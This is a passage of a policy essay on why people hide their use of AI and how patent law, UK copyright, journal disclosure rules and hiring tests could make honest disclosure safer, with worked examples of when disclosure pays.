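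Congress could instead forbid courts to strike down a patent because an AI's contribution made the list of inventors wrong. It has done something similar with the rule that applicants must describe the best way they know of carrying out their invention. The rule still applies, but courts can no longer invalidate a patent because an applicant broke it. However, people who contributed nothing could then name themselves as inventors at less risk, and honest applicants would be no better off.

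The public accepts the higher prices that patents bring because it wants to encourage people to invent. The argument for requiring a human inventor is that models need no such encouragement, so if they can produce good ideas for almost nothing, the public would be paying for ideas it would have got anyway. Rai also doubts that the word "inventor" in the Constitution covers anything but people, though the appeals courts that ruled against Thaler relied on statutes and left the constitutional question open.

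For drugs, though, coming up with the idea may cost less than testing it. A company won't pay for clinical trials if competitors can copy the pill as soon as regulators approve it, whether a person or an AI thought of the molecule. If general-purpose AI someday makes reliable inventions without human input, Rai would rely less on patents and more on the periods of exclusivity that regulators grant to companies that supply safety data. A company would then earn its protection by running trials, which it can easily prove, and would gain nothing by hiding its use of AI.

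### Protecting applicants who disclose

For now, Rai would keep the requirement for a human inventor but offer applicants legal protection in return for describing how people and AI worked together, in about as much detail as Insilico's two-page account of its lung drug. If the people had contributed enough, the examiner would say so on the record. Courts could treat that statement as a safe harbour, protecting applicants who disclose from the challenge that no person had invented the drug. Rai would also limit the use of the description as evidence that the invention was obvious.

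In the earlier drug example, the break-even point was 25%, because a company that admitted an AI's role got nothing. Suppose a safe harbour gives an open applicant an 80% chance of a secure patent, and the company drops the drug before the trials if the examiner refuses. Disclosure is then worth 80, and the break-even point falls to 5%. But if the whole idea came from a model, the examiner should refuse the patent, so the break-even point stays at 25% and the applicant has as much reason as before to hide the AI's role. The safe harbour therefore helps people who did a good part of the work but are afraid to say that AI did the rest.

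The proposal has become harder to carry out since Rai made it. It built on the 2024 guidance, and the stricter 2025 test leaves examiners less room to approve a joint effort. The patent office also can't bind courts, so a firm promise would have to come from Congress or the courts.

Ebrahim (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Inventions & Patent Disclosure*, also proposed rewarding applicants who disclose more about their use of AI. As an alternative, applicants would deposit data, as they can already deposit a sample of a microorganism that is hard to describe in words. But a drug company's data may be its most valuable secret, so depositing it could harm the company more than admitting that it had used AI. Ebrahim accepts that others may be unable to repeat an invention even when the applicant has disclosed the AI, because it is hard to explain how the model reached its answer.

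Ebrahim worried more that AI could overwhelm the patent office with applications for inventions that nobody has made or tested but that look as though somebody had. This is a serious objection to owner filing, because a company could submit every plausible molecule its model produced without finding a person to sign for any of them.

The human-inventor rule does little to stop such filings now, since examiners presume that the named people are the inventors. A better filter would test the invention. US law requires a patented invention to be useful, but Rai considers the present test of usefulness very lax. Rai would make applicants show, through reasoning, testing or a sound method of discovery, that an ordinary scientist in the field would find the invention reliable. Rai would apply a similar standard to earlier publications, so that someone who posted a million untested molecules online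 could not block later patents on the few that worked.

A stricter test would take examiners more time and might hurt start-ups, which often need an early patent to raise money. Rai answers that small companies could rely on cheap evidence, such as predictions from the public toxicity models that the US drug regulator is developing. That would help with drugs, but many industries have no such models.

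### A shorter copyright for AI-made works

Under a 1988 provision, British law already gives 50 years of copyright to text, pictures and music that a computer generates without a human author. It treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author, which with a general-purpose AI is usually the person who typed the prompt. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the aim was to encourage investment in AI. Ministers also had weather maps and statistical data in mind.

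An illustrator who admits that a model made a whole picture loses little under British law, which still grants 50 years of copyright, whereas an American illustrator who admits this gets none.

The UK government now wants to remove the provision. The government found minimal evidence that anyone uses it, and 78% of those who answered its online questions opposed keeping it. It also argues that AI can now produce such works in large quantities at little cost, so their makers need no special incentive, and that the United States and China attract more AI investment without an equivalent right. The provision is also confusing because it covers only original works, and courts now define originality by an author's personal creative choices, which a work without a human author can't contain.

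The government published this proposal in March 2026 but has not carried it out. In October the chair of the Commons culture committee, Caroline Dinenage, wrote to the minister about AI and copyright policy more generally. In her letter, House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she complains that the government has not yet said what regulatory action it will take, and asks which minister is in charge.

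People rarely use the provision, but that is weak evidence against it. Britain has no copyright register, so people don't have to declare whether a person or a model made a work unless there is a dispute. Until then they can claim ordinary copyright. AI-made recordings and films would also keep the separate protection that British law gives to any recording, even one of birdsong. India, New Zealand, Hong Kong and Singapore have similar provisions, but their courts have hardly tested them.

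Removing the provision would give people in Britain a new reason to hide what AI did. Works that a person made with AI's help would keep full protection, so the owner of a wholly generated picture would benefit from exaggerating the human part.

Some people who responded to the government suggested a shorter right instead, mostly lasting 2 to 10 years. The table shows estimates of how much of an ordinary copyright's value a shorter right would preserve, assuming that ordinary copyright lasts 100 years and discounting future income by 5% a year.

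| Length of right | Work whose income halves every year | Work with steady income |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 77% | 9% |
| 5 years | 98% | 22% |
| 10 years | Nearly 100% | 39% |
| 50 years | 100% | 92% |

Most novels and pictures are probably closer to the middle column. Suppose the owner of a wholly AI-written novel claims ordinary copyright and loses everything if found out. Under the American rule, the owner gains by lying unless discovery is certain, because admitting that AI wrote the novel earns nothing. If owners who declared AI authorship got a two-year right, lying would pay only if the chance of discovery were below 23%. The right would have to depend on the declaration, or people would have no reason to make one.

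Writers and artists have good reason to resist even this. Copyright helps people earn a living from creative work, and a publisher that could own AI-written novels would have less reason to pay a novelist. Many who responded to the UK government feared that AI works would flood the market. An owner of millions of generated pictures could also threaten artists whose work happened to resemble one of them.

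A narrower right would deal with the last of these problems. Some respondents suggested protecting AI works as British law protects sound recordings, so that the owner could stop people from copying the file but not from making something similar. The United States gives AI text no copyright, yet such text is already common in self-published novels on Amazon. Granting copyright might still make the flooding worse.

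The argument about paying novelists is harder to answer. If only human work can be owned, publishers have a reason to commission it, and any right in AI works weakens that reason. But the advantage to human authors depends on publishers and courts knowing which books people wrote, and the present American rule encourages people to hide that information.

### Asking researchers for less

Journals could make honest reporting easier without changing any law. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to Basics* (2026), Staiman suggests replacing written accounts of AI use with checkboxes. Authors would have to declare AI help with study design, data, statistics or code, but not with brainstorming, drafting, editing or translation. Journals would announce that AI use is not a reason to reject a paper. They would not punish authors for not declaring AI help with writing, but they would correct or retract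 papers whose AI-assisted analysis turned out to be wrong or invented.

For writing, this makes AI use irrelevant, which should remove most of the fear among researchers who use a model to improve their English. For analysis, it makes reporting quicker but not necessarily safer. Staiman wants editors to closely examine papers whose authors tick the boxes for statistics or code, so an author can avoid that scrutiny by leaving the boxes blank. Journals could remove this penalty for disclosure by examining all analysis equally closely, though that would take more work.

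Staiman would also have authors confirm that AI "did not replace my judgment in analytical decisions". This again makes human contribution a condition. An author who let an agent choose the statistical tests and then checked them carefully would have to either confirm something doubtful or admit to breaking the rule.

Asking every author about AI use is not enough by itself. BMJ Group did so in 2024, and only 5.7% of manuscripts came with a disclosure. Clearer thresholds for disclosure might help more, but they would have to be similar across journals for authors to learn them. STM's *Global reporting standard for AI disclosure in research* describes a joint effort on this by the publishers' association STM, the Committee on Publication Ethics and two international science bodies. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (2026) reports that, at a conference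 in May, the group discussed when disclosure becomes necessary and which categories of use to list, and that it planned a second consultation for July.

Journals could also withhold disclosure statements from reviewers until they have scored the paper. Li (2026), in *AI Disclosure Without Protection*, calls it a governance gap that publishers and conferences require disclosure but don't protect the authors who comply. Castellacci and colleagues cite a finding that people rated a manuscript's quality 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale when they learned that AI had assisted with it.

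The objection is that reviewers need to know when a model ran the analysis, because models make different mistakes from people. A journal could meet much of this objection by showing reviewers the full code and methods at the start, and the statement about AI only after they had scored the paper. Reviewers could then ask for further checks, but would have to justify their decision if they lowered the score.

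Some researchers would go further and drop disclosure altogether. A reviewer commenting on Staiman's earlier article in The Scholarly Kitchen thought journals should judge papers by their quality and ignore whether AI was used. The reviewer had recently rejected three manuscripts and complained of a flood of fluent papers with little substance. Another commenter replied that judging every paper on its merits isn't practical if submissions rise tenfold, and expected editors to rely more on authors' reputations. That would hurt unknown researchers, who are among those who could gain most from AI help.

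Castellacci and colleagues consider a comparison with chess, where using a computer counts as doping because the game exists to test unaided thinking. Science exists to produce knowledge, so the comparison suggests that AI help should be acceptable. But because universities also use papers to decide whom to hire and promote, Castellacci and colleagues want disclosure of AI use to be compulsory, standardised and verifiable.

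This is a strong argument against Staiman's exemption for brainstorming. Where an idea came from matters a great deal to a committee choosing a professor, even if it may not matter to someone repeating the experiment. But the committee could ask candidates about their ideas directly and leave journals to judge whether the results are sound.

Staiman thinks the rules on sharing research data show that people comply when rules are clear and honesty benefits them, while Castellacci and colleagues point out that researchers still comply with those rules irregularly. Both can be right, which suggests that journals need to make it safe to disclose AI use and also check some of the disclosures.

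### Hiring tests that allow AI

An employer can remove the reason for hiding AI use by letting every candidate use AI, as some already do, and scoring the candidate's judgement. For example, the employer could give candidates a model's report containing several serious errors to find and correct. If the employer supplied the model, candidates who could afford a better one would have no advantage. The employer could also see what candidates asked the model and which answers they rejected, and so learn more about their AI use than from a declaration.

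Such a test may miss skills that the employer needs, such as a nurse's ability to calculate a dose when the computers are down. Castellacci and colleagues also describe two experiments by Lehmann and colleagues in which people learned to program with or without a language model. The groups learned equally well on average. But people who had the model write solutions covered more material and understood less of it, while people who asked it for explanations understood more. Two candidates could therefore produce equally good code with AI even if only one understood it. A task that involves finding errors would probably distinguish them, but one scored only on the finished code might not.

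Allowing AI can also make scores less informative. Suppose that on an unaided test, differences in skill contribute a standard deviation of 10 points to candidates' scores, and luck contributes 5. Skill then accounts for 80% of the variance. If a model does most of the work and the contribution from skill shrinks to 3 points while luck stays the same, skill accounts for only 26%. Even if every candidate followed the rules, the employer would be choosing among them largely at random.

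A test that allows AI therefore has to focus on what people still do better than the model, and that keeps changing. Hume had to redesign Anthropic's AI-permitted test twice as the company's models improved. An employer that can't keep redesigning its test would probably learn more from a short supervised test without AI, even if its staff use AI every day.
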